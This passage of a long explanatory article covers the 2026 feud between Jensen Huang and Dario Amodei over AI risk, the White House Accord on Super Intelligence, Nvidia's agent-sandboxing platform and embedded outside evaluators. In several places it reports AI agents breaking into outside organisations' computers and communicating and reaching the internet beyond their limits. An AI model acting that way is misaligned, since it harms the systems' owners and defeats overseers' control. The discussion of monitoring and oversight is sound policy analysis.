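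Klein then raised the open letter that Marks and other lab employees had signed, which says competition keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Huang rejected this, saying nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. But labs can be under pressure to hurry without anyone ordering them to, and if they are under no pressure, it is hard to explain why most of them would neglect verification as badly as his own figures imply.

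董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* that Huang also said Nvidia's computing power would never go to a system that people had no part in evaluating. That could limit the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and approve their successors alone. It is unclear how Nvidia would enforce such a rule once customers own the chips.

On September 28 Nvidia introduced a product based on this argument, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Hong described its two main parts. OpenShell puts agents in isolated environments and restricts their access to files, networks and credentials. Sentry runs outside the agent's software, on separate Nvidia processors, and is meant to stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its boundary. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said that "from what we know" the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if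 labs had been using it for model evaluation.

That is plausible, because the agents needed a way to communicate and access to the internet, and tighter restrictions could have blocked both. It is also a vendor's opinion of its own product. Eighteen days after Huang joked about industries that create a problem to create demand, his company was selling a remedy for rogue agents. This doesn't make the remedy useless or the problem imaginary, and security companies deserve the same benefit of the doubt. In the press release, Huang said that society will realize AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety," which implies that it is still unsolved.

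### The harm done by alarm

In the Klein interview, Huang also argued that warnings of catastrophe themselves do damage, for example by convincing young people that AI will take their jobs and so scaring them away from college. He said people should not think that "just because you're an alarmist that you're doing a social good." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quoted him as saying of AI doomers that "their track record is horrible." On September 24, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reported another phrase from the same conversation, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity.

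Huang is right that warnings can do harm and that people who give them should take this into account. But in his example, a student gives up on college because of unemployment forecasts, not because of Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk. Huang should also welcome one effect of the month's warnings. In the essay that alarmed investors, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, who do the kind of auditing that Huang told Klein he supports.

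Huang's example of the poor track record was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Klein had asked about Hinton's estimate of the risk that AI destroys society. The radiology forecast was wrong, which is a fair reason to trust Hinton's timing less. But it concerned how quickly AI would replace one profession, so it is weak evidence about whether people can control systems far more capable than today's. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also did not make that forecast. Warnings about 2030 can't be checked against events until then, and Huang's 0% estimate can't be checked yet either.

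### Who took which side

Huang's views on regulation were very close to those of the Trump administration and its allies in Congress. 凤凰网 noted that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI and an All-In host, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both said AI companies should mainly manage safety themselves. Huang and Trump also agreed that the warnings of an existential threat were exaggerated.

Trump and Huang differed more about whether there is a real problem. In September Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX," while Huang wanted outside auditors and was prepared to close the labs in an extreme case. The administration's actions were less dismissive than Trump's language. 鲍 reported that the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI in June and set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity flaws, which suggests it didn't see cyber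 fears as only sales talk.

Amodei had more support that week among the heads of the large AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed his call for a slowdown within hours. Elon Musk agreed and proposed that leading companies test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed broader third-party testing in an internal memo and warned that companies must take the time to make the technology safe.

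The best-known skeptics came from outside those companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, mocked Amodei for claiming in 2019 that GPT-2, an early, very weak language model, was too dangerous to release openly. The investor Michael Burry called the united front "self-serving" and argued that warnings of danger work as hype before companies go public. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, said that AI companies stoke fears of extinction to avoid discussing actual harms such as autonomous weapons.

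Burry and Gebru share Huang's suspicion of the companies' motives, but neither is much of an ally. Burry also suspects that the talk of a slowdown hides growth that is already slowing, which would be very bad for Nvidia. Gebru distinguished actual harms from imagined ones, much as Huang did at the G20 meeting when he argued for less regulation, but she was accusing the industry of evading scrutiny.

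## How did Anthropic respond, and what followed?

Neither Anthropic, Amodei nor Jack Clark appears to have replied directly to the CBS interview. Huang had named nobody, so by replying, Anthropic would have identified itself as his target. Amodei had already answered this kind of criticism in June, when he hit back at critics of his "doom marketing," including Huang, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

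Amodei kept up his warnings elsewhere. *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed him, Altman, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as the speakers for September 23, three days after the broadcast. The New York Times published Huang's conversation with Ezra Klein the same day, and Scribner reported Huang's complaint that predictions of doom "are hurtful."

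Anthropic was giving investors a similar warning. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company had cautioned in its leaked IPO prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This is only modest evidence of sincerity. Lawyers tend to put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, and Michael Burry had argued that talk of danger works as hype before a share sale. But companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so inventing a danger there would be risky.

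### What happened at the White House lunch?

On Sunday, September 27, Trump had a private dinner with Amodei, who had called for safeguards that the president rejected, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Hours earlier, Trump had summed up his approach to AI as "Let's go and let's win," which Constantin (2026) used as a headline.

Two days later Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met about two dozen chief executives over lunch in the East Room. Huang sat to Trump's right and Musk to his left, according to the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Read the deal*. The report described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

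The only accounts of what Huang and Amodei said to each other that day come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They told The Wall Street Journal that Huang and other technology executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and that he replied that it was important to be honest. Stan (2026) repeated the story in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* and noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it.

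Retellings of the Journal's story differ on where the exchange happened. Stan put it at the lunch. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026) placed it afterwards in the Roosevelt Room, where a smaller group of executives and White House aides was settling the text of a joint safety statement. In that version, the executives asked Amodei why he spoke in such extreme terms about AI models' abilities and risks. He told them that companies should describe their models' abilities truthfully and not play down the dangers. 金融界's *英伟达、Meta等AI巨头质疑Anthropic“过度警告”* (2026) mentioned cyberattacks and extreme unemployment, but not extinction.

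The story is believable because both men take the same positions in it as they do in public. It is less clear how much of the questioning came from Huang. Many people in the room disagreed with Amodei, and some may have wanted to show that he was isolated.

If the account is right, the executives' question about Amodei's tone was milder than the suspicion of ulterior motives that Huang had voiced on television. Amodei's answer works as a reply to both, and it is probably the closest he came to answering the CBS interview. It does not settle whether the warnings are accurate, because people can honestly overestimate a risk.

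Amodei also told reporters outside the White House that day that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them "is still under discussion," according to Rugaber and colleagues. 凤凰网 reported that he was hopeful that industry and government could win safely if they worked together, and that Trump praised him.

### Who wrote the accord, and what does it require?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main author of the statement the executives agreed to, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that the conversation was with Johnson, who sat next to him.

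Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. These details also come from anonymous sources, but Semafor and Politico each had several, and their accounts agree.

Trump and six companies signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but Stan reported that their companies did not sign.

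The text is a single page, plus a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or otherwise gain access in unintended ways.
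- An internal team to check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility of making these measures law.

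The accord has no penalties or timeline, and nobody can enforce it. Johnson called it a "statement of principles" and Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they can't see inside each other's labs, and the Hugging Face incident began inside a lab. Trump was also considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, though he named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

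### Does it reflect Huang's view or Amodei's?

The accord mostly reflects Huang's position. He wanted no new laws and no coordinated slowdown, and the accord contains neither. It does include weaker versions of some of what Amodei had asked for in his three-step plan.

| Issue | Huang | Amodei | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Unnecessary | Governments should require outside evaluators | Voluntary, with laws possible later |
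| Outside checks | Favors third-party auditors | Evaluators with employee-like access who can publish | An independent auditor or evaluator of each company's controls |
| Common standards | Each company judges its own work | Frontier companies should share them | Regular meetings to develop them |
| Speed | As fast as safety allows | Agreed limits | No limits |

The outside checks differ substantially. An auditor assessing whether a company's controls work might visit once a year and read what the company provides. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be there all the time and would examine the models and their training as well as the controls. Either arrangement could satisfy the accord.

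The accord is stricter in one respect than the test Huang set on CBS, which was whether a product is ready for release. Its controls also apply during training. Months before customers could use a model, a company that followed the controls properly would have to watch for the kind of behavior OpenAI's agents showed in July.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already considered a stronger form of self-regulation, an industry body modeled on those in finance, 金融界 reported, citing the Journal. In American finance, such a body writes rules for its member firms and can fine or expel them. The companies dropped the plan because Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk worried that it would give the leading AI companies more power. Their concern is reasonable, since established firms could write rules that keep newcomers out. But dropping the plan left no body to enforce the industry's promises.

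Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier that month, but the accord doesn't mention one. The White House was unlikely to support a slowdown, as Trump promised that same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Without government support, a joint slowdown might also have broken antitrust law.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If Basu was right, Amodei had signed an accord that its supporters could cite as a reason not to do more. He presumably thought outside audits and board oversight were worth having anyway.

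Both sides could cite events at OpenAI that week. The day before the lunch, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. This supports Huang's view that a company can hold itself back. But on the day of the lunch, as Basu noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. OpenAI showed restraint only after a public scandal, and it is hard to know whether it would have done so otherwise.

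There was less progress toward the agreements with authoritarian governments that Amodei hoped for. The United States and China had agreed during Xi's visit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump made clear on September 29 that he did not want to cooperate much further. "Because we're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?"

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

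The accord's title came from a separate campaign in which Huang played a large part. On the day of the lunch, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." He also asked Congress to put the new term into law.

Huang was leading the push for the change, according to an Axios report that Stan relayed. He used the term twice in a post and repeatedly on a White House panel. When he slipped and said "AI," he corrected himself and told the audience, "I am going to get good at this." It is unclear whether the idea was originally his or Trump's. Stan, citing a YouGov poll, wrote that the public had not adopted the term.

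The new name makes the argument about risk harder to follow. In the debate over Coxon's resignation, superintelligence meant a future kind of AI, and Hubinger was worried about that rather than current models. Under the executive order, the term covers everything from today's chatbots to the systems he fears. An official who says super intelligence is safe could be right about today's chatbots but badly wrong about those future systems.

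Superintelligence is also an odd term for Huang to promote. In July he told Washington not to let science fiction influence policy, and until recently the word appeared mostly in science fiction and in the writings of people who worry about AI.

### What the two companies did

The day before the lunch, Nvidia introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to control agents from testing through deployment. It therefore had a product ready for one of the accord's main demands, that AI models stay out of systems they shouldn't access. Hong pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, but that more security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. Because Nvidia can profit from fear of AI too, Huang's financial interest in playing down the danger is a little less simple than it seems. A coordinated slowdown would still probably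 cost the company a lot.

Anthropic's main step was giving six METR staff employee-like access to the company, which it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Amodei had promised this arrangement eight days before the CBS broadcast, so it was not a reply to Huang. It does bear on the suggestion that Anthropic has ulterior motives, because a company inventing dangers for commercial gain would be taking a risk by letting outsiders look around and publish what they find. But the arrangement also helps Anthropic's reputation as the careful AI company, so it isn't proof of good faith. A lot depends on how narrow the redactions turn out to be, and METR's first reports will be better evidence than the announcement.

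Six people can't examine everything a company of Anthropic's size does, but they can learn much more than visitors can. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two of them from METR, had six days at OpenAI's offices and arrived after the damage was done.

OpenAI took a similar step in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Amodei had wanted governments to require such assessments of Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI agreed to them without a federal requirement. This gives some support to Huang's belief in voluntary action, although OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then.

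Nvidia's platform and Anthropic's evaluators address different failures, and a lab could sensibly use both. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude models reached real outside systems because someone had mistakenly left a hacking test connected to the internet. Software that blocks connections by default might have prevented this. An evaluator with access might have noticed the mistake, or at least ensured that the public got an accurate account. Neither measure stops a model from trying to exceed its limits, which is the problem that Marks said nobody has robustly solved.

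### Later remarks

At the White House, Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Amodei could have said the same, but the two still disagreed about whether companies can earn that trust without slowing down.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that the risk could become very small, though not exactly zero, which may have been an indirect answer to Huang's 0% figure. But he also objected to treating the risk as a fixed number, and that objection applies to confident forecasts of doom as much as to Huang's reassurance.

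On November 25, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei had accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Amodei may have had Huang in mind, but "rival" fits the heads of other AI labs better, since Nvidia is mainly a supplier to those labs.

### Whom did the public believe?

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans from September 17 to 20 found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. It also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times. CBS released the first parts of Huang's interview on September 18 and broadcast it on the poll's last day, so these figures are weak evidence of whether he changed anyone's mind.

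The public was closer to Amodei on the question of speed. The 73% figure is harder to assign to a side, because Huang also thinks AI labs put too little effort into verification, and someone who agrees with him about that could still be counted among the worried.

Neither question was about extinction, and people have other reasons to want a slowdown. Many communities oppose new data centers because of electricity costs and other local effects, and some people may fear for their jobs. The poll therefore shows that a majority of Americans liked Amodei's remedy, but not that they shared Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

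## How did the feud begin, and whose interests are at stake?

Huang questioned Amodei's motives fifteen months before he told CBS about "ulterior reasons." On June 11, 2025, at a press briefing during the VivaTech trade show in Paris, someone asked him about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says.

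Huang took Amodei to believe that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that it will put everyone out of work, "which explains why they should be the only company building it." Huang thought safety required openness. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

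An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" can build safe and powerful AI. He had called for a national transparency standard requiring AI developers, including Anthropic, to disclose their models' capabilities and risks to the public and policymakers. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep AI for Anthropic alone, and in the reported remarks Huang did not quote Amodei saying anything of the kind.

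There is more evidence for a weaker version of the charge. Coxon wrote in 2026 that people at Anthropic race because they trust nobody else to reach superintelligence responsibly. Someone who believes this will want their own company to stay ahead, but doesn't necessarily want the government to ban everyone else.

### Control and regulatory capture

Amodei responded on July 30, 2025, on a podcast hosted by the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely, and therefore wants to control the industry, was an "outrageous lie." Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that Amodei was also angry at people who call him a doomer who "wants to slow things down." Amodei said his father's death had taught him how urgent the benefits of AI are. He also called the argument that nobody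 can build AI safely "nonsense."

Less than fourteen months later, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, though not to halt. His critics' claim in July 2025 that he wanted this now seems premature but not wrong.

An Nvidia spokesperson responded to the podcast with a counter-accusation, telling Lichtenberg that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules protect them from competitors instead. The AI industry loosely uses "open source" to describe models that anyone can download, run and modify.

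Amodei had called open source a "red herring" on the podcast, because language models are opaque even to people who can download them. He has a point, since you can't tell how a model works just by reading its billions of numbers. But outside researchers can test a downloaded model as much as they like, whereas for a closed model they depend on the access its developer allows. Huang was presumably referring to this dependence when he spoke of the dark room. Anthropic gave a few outsiders access when it admitted embedded evaluators in October 2026. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favor open models, because the companies that run them need chips, and few of those companies can design their own as Google and Amazon do.

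### From "doomer narrative" to "God complex"

In January 2026 Huang complained on the podcast *No Priors* that "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative." He said PhDs and chief executives were taking end-of-the-world scenarios to governments, and asked what their intentions were and why they wanted regulations that would "suffocate startups." When co-host Elad Gil asked whether he thought it was regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*.

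He was similarly vague on CBS eight months later. He may simply not have wanted to accuse his customers outright, since Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on Nvidia's chips.

On *No Priors*, Huang acknowledged that the pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things," but he said 90% of the messaging was about doom and thought it was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. He was not afraid himself because he thought no researcher had any reasonable ability to create "God AI," his term for a single system that masters language, biology and physics. He placed its arrival on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale. If he believes that, he could find talk of superintelligence within a few years absurd even without a commercial motive.

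Huang's mildest remark came on March 19, 2026, at Nvidia's technology conference, when someone asked him how Anthropic could have better handled its difficult contract negotiations with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reported that he called the desire to warn people about AI's capabilities "really terrific" and added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good." This is reasonable advice about tone, but it is hard to follow when the content is frightening. If Hubinger thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, he can't say so without scaring people. It would be better to object that a warning goes beyond the evidence.

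Huang came closer to that complaint in the spring. In an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, he said it was "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He blamed chief executives who "adopt a God complex, and before you know it you know everything." Ma (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* that Huang named nobody. Huang described them as "people who are like me, CEOs," and granted that those who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help.

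To accuse people of having a God complex is to call them overconfident, and overconfident people believe what they say. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the same people have hidden motives. Overconfidence is also the fairer criticism, because anyone can check a forecast against the evidence for it, but only the forecaster knows the motive. Huang's own forecast of 0% could also be criticized as overconfident.

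### Doom as marketing

In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, Amodei said he wanted to "push back hard" against the charge that his warnings are marketing. He said that in every interview he discusses ways to address the risks, from tax policy to what the new jobs will be, and that his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* has five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. He blamed three-second clips on social media for making people think the warnings are a "marketing-based stunt." The News International also quotes him as saying that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming."

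These examples suggest he was mostly defending his warnings about employment. They are good evidence that he doesn't only want to frighten people, but they don't rule out marketing as a motive, since a company can propose remedies and still benefit from the attention. His critics could also point to the timing, because Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock-market listing.

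In July, Huang told Axios that predictions of the end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs were "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He also made his most direct accusation so far, again without naming anyone, that some companies hope the government will help them by "creating regulations to their advantage."

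That is very likely true, but it is also true of nearly every large company, including Nvidia. Huang, whom Axios described as influential with the Trump administration, used the same interview to argue against restrictions on the technology his company supplies, and that position can be as self-interested as asking for more rules.

### How much business do the two companies do?

Nvidia and Anthropic became partners while Huang and Amodei were still arguing. On November 18, 2025, five months after the briefing in Paris, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft committed up to $5 billion. Huang, Amodei and Microsoft's Satya Nadella met to discuss the deal, according to Nvidia. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to contract for up to one gigawatt more, according to Anthropic (2025). TechInformed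 reported that this capacity would run on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Some of the money Nvidia invests therefore returns to it, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia.

Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. InterCapital, an investment firm, described a contract worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic also relies heavily on Nvidia's competitors. Amazon, which designs the Trainium chip, was still Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner at the time of the 2025 deal, and Google supplies Anthropic with TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

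Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish for investors before its listing in November 2026, gave figures for most of these relationships. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reported those to Microsoft and Broadcom, a chip designer that works with Google on TPUs.

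| Supplier | What Anthropic has committed to pay | Period | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | Probably TPUs |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Probably TPUs |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Through June 2033 | Nvidia, at least for the 2025 deal |
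| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | Through May 2029 | Nvidia |

Microsoft and SpaceX account for only about a fifth of the total in the table, and Nvidia receives only part of what they charge. But the table is incomplete. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's registration statement, put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Nvidia's true share could be quite different, but Anthropic is clearly an important source of demand for Nvidia's chips and one of the best advertisements for its rivals' chips.

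Nvidia's investment was also small by both companies' standards. On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei called for a slowdown, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* that Nvidia was considering buying $10 billion of stock in the listing. Nvidia made the purchase in November, alongside six other suppliers, including its competitor AMD. At $83 a share, it received about 120.5 million shares, or 0.91% of Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors infers that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled the promise of November 2025.

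### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia's main interest is in AI development continuing at full speed, because it then sells more chips. Its shares fell 3.4% on September 14, amid the calls for a slowdown. At the $5 trillion valuation Nvidia had reached in 2025, that drop would be worth $170 billion, or seventeen times what it invested in Anthropic. Any loyalty the investment might create is trivial compared with a loss of that size. Nvidia would also like to sell more chips in China, but Amodei supports the export controls that restrict those sales.

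Anthropic's interests are harder to assess because they conflict. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, laid out the regulatory capture argument in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could block models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argued that this would suit a company rich enough to pay for the tests, and that Anthropic could manage compliance rules that a ten-person startup could not. If open models disappeared as a result, he argued, their users would have to buy access from companies such as Anthropic.

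His point about open models is the most persuasive. A startup of ten people is unlikely to train a model powerful enough to need Amodei's tests, but it may well build its product on someone else's open model. If that model could not pass the tests, or its developer could not afford them, the startup would lose a cheap alternative to Claude. Miller is less convincing on export controls, which he lists as another part of Amodei's program. He argues that they have backfired by spurring China to build its own chip industry. That may be a good objection to the policy, but it does not explain how Anthropic profits from it.

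Safety rules can be justified and still help large companies. Drug approval, for example, keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps small firms out. Whether Amodei's proposal would amount to regulatory capture depends on details such as who pays for the tests, where the threshold lies and whether the testers are independent of the companies they test. The proposal would also have given the government the power to block Anthropic's own models.

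Anthropic might also gain from the attention its warnings attract, since describing its product as dangerously powerful could make it more appealing to customers and shareholders. Its listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, the most in history and more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The warnings evidently did not ruin the sale, but it is much harder to say whether they helped, since Anthropic also had fast-growing revenue and a very successful product.

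The registration statement is some evidence against the marketing theory. If talk of doom sold shares, a document addressed to investors would be a good place for it. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thought it was playing down the danger quite a lot. If he is right, Anthropic probably does not think that frightening investors is good for its share price. His reading is still awkward for Anthropic, because it fits Coxon's complaint that AI executives soften their language in public.

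A binding slowdown would be expensive for Anthropic. The company must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage," so it could end up paying for computing power it was not allowed to use for training. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

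Amodei, however, wants everyone to accept the limits together, and Mowshowitz read the filing as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The effect on Anthropic would then depend on the kind of limit. If every company improved its models at the same reduced rate, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. If they agreed on a ceiling that no model may pass, the companies behind could catch up. Amodei has not settled on either version in enough detail for anyone to calculate what Anthropic would gain or lose.

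### Does a motive make a claim false?

A speaker's interest affects how far listeners should rely on their word, but not whether the claim is true. If a roofer who would earn money from the repair says that a roof leaks, the way to find out is still to look at the roof.

As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and then an expert warns of it. If the expert would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, and the listener should raise the estimate to about 14%. If the expert has something to sell and would give the warning 90% of the time either way, the warning carries no information. The listener should then keep the estimate at 5% rather than drop it to zero, because the expert's having something to sell isn't evidence that the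 danger is unreal.

The same reasoning applies to Huang. If Nvidia's chief executive would call AI safe whether or not it was, his reassurance is very weak evidence that it is safe, but it does not follow that AI is dangerous. Someone who distrusts both men equally should rely on other evidence, such as the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident and the state of alignment research.

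On CBS, Huang seems to have inferred a hidden motive because he considered the warnings baseless. If he then used that motive to discredit the warnings, his argument would be circular. He needs independent evidence either that the warnings are baseless or that the people making them don't believe them.

Motives are also very easy to invent. There is no evidence that Huang belittled Anthropic's leaders on television to get a discount on its stock, but a suspicious person could conclude that he did. In September Nvidia was considering investing a fixed $10 billion in Anthropic's stock at whatever price the listing set, so a lower price would have bought it more shares. At $74, the middle of the range Anthropic first proposed, it would have received about 14.7 million more shares than it did at $83, though that gain would have been tiny for Nvidia. The claim that Amodei warns of catastrophe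 to sell shares is about as well supported as this story about Huang.

### How could anyone tell whether they mean it?

Actions against a company's own interest are better evidence of its sincerity than statements. In the 2025 podcast, Amodei himself asked for "more people willing to go against their interest." Anthropic's record is mixed. It takes some risk by letting in evaluators who can publish unfavorable findings. It also took a risk in its dispute with the Pentagon, a powerful customer, although that dispute was about how the government may use AI, not about extinction. Slowing down even if its competitors did not would have been far more convincing, but Anthropic declined to do it. Amodei can reply that this would only hand the lead to less careful companies, which is a serious argument, but one that a company that cared only about winning would also make.

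Anthropic cannot easily blame its shareholders if it never makes a larger sacrifice. It is a public benefit corporation, which by law must balance its owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, through a single share that pays them nothing. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can appoint most of the board. Ordinary investors therefore could not remove Amodei for putting safety before profit, though this structure does not commit anyone to doing so.

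Warnings that people gave before they could profit from them are also good evidence of sincerity. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei was the lead author of an early research paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. His 2019 warning about GPT-2, which Yann LeCun mocked him for, counts against his judgment but suggests he was sincere, since he was worrying about far weaker models two years before Anthropic existed. However, he was working at OpenAI by then, and it could also benefit from attention. According to Nolan, many of Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI over its direction and safety culture.

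Someone who exaggerates a danger for gain should also sound more alarmed in public than among friends. Coxon and Marks said that fear at Anthropic is greater in private and among senior staff. Hubinger's statement that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence is not a sales pitch either. All this makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, at least among the researchers. But they could still be sincerely wrong, and people who work together on a shared mission can persuade each other of something false.

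Huang's sincerity is harder to test because he has led Nvidia since its founding in 1993, so there is no earlier period when he talked about AI without a chip business to protect. The best evidence for it is statements that go slightly against Nvidia's interest. He told Ezra Klein that most labs neglect verification and that the labs would have to shut down if containment proved impossible. The statement about shutting down is weak evidence, since he doesn't think containment is impossible. Supporting a measure that would reduce chip sales would be stronger evidence, but he does not appear to have done so.

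On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. The Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings* (2026) noted that he left a week before Anthropic's listing, with Nvidia's $10 billion pledge still outstanding. As a co-founder, he presumably still owns a great deal of Nvidia stock, but he no longer has a duty to promote its products. If he still puts the risk at 0%, that will be somewhat better evidence that he believes it.

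## Will AI destroy half of entry-level office jobs?

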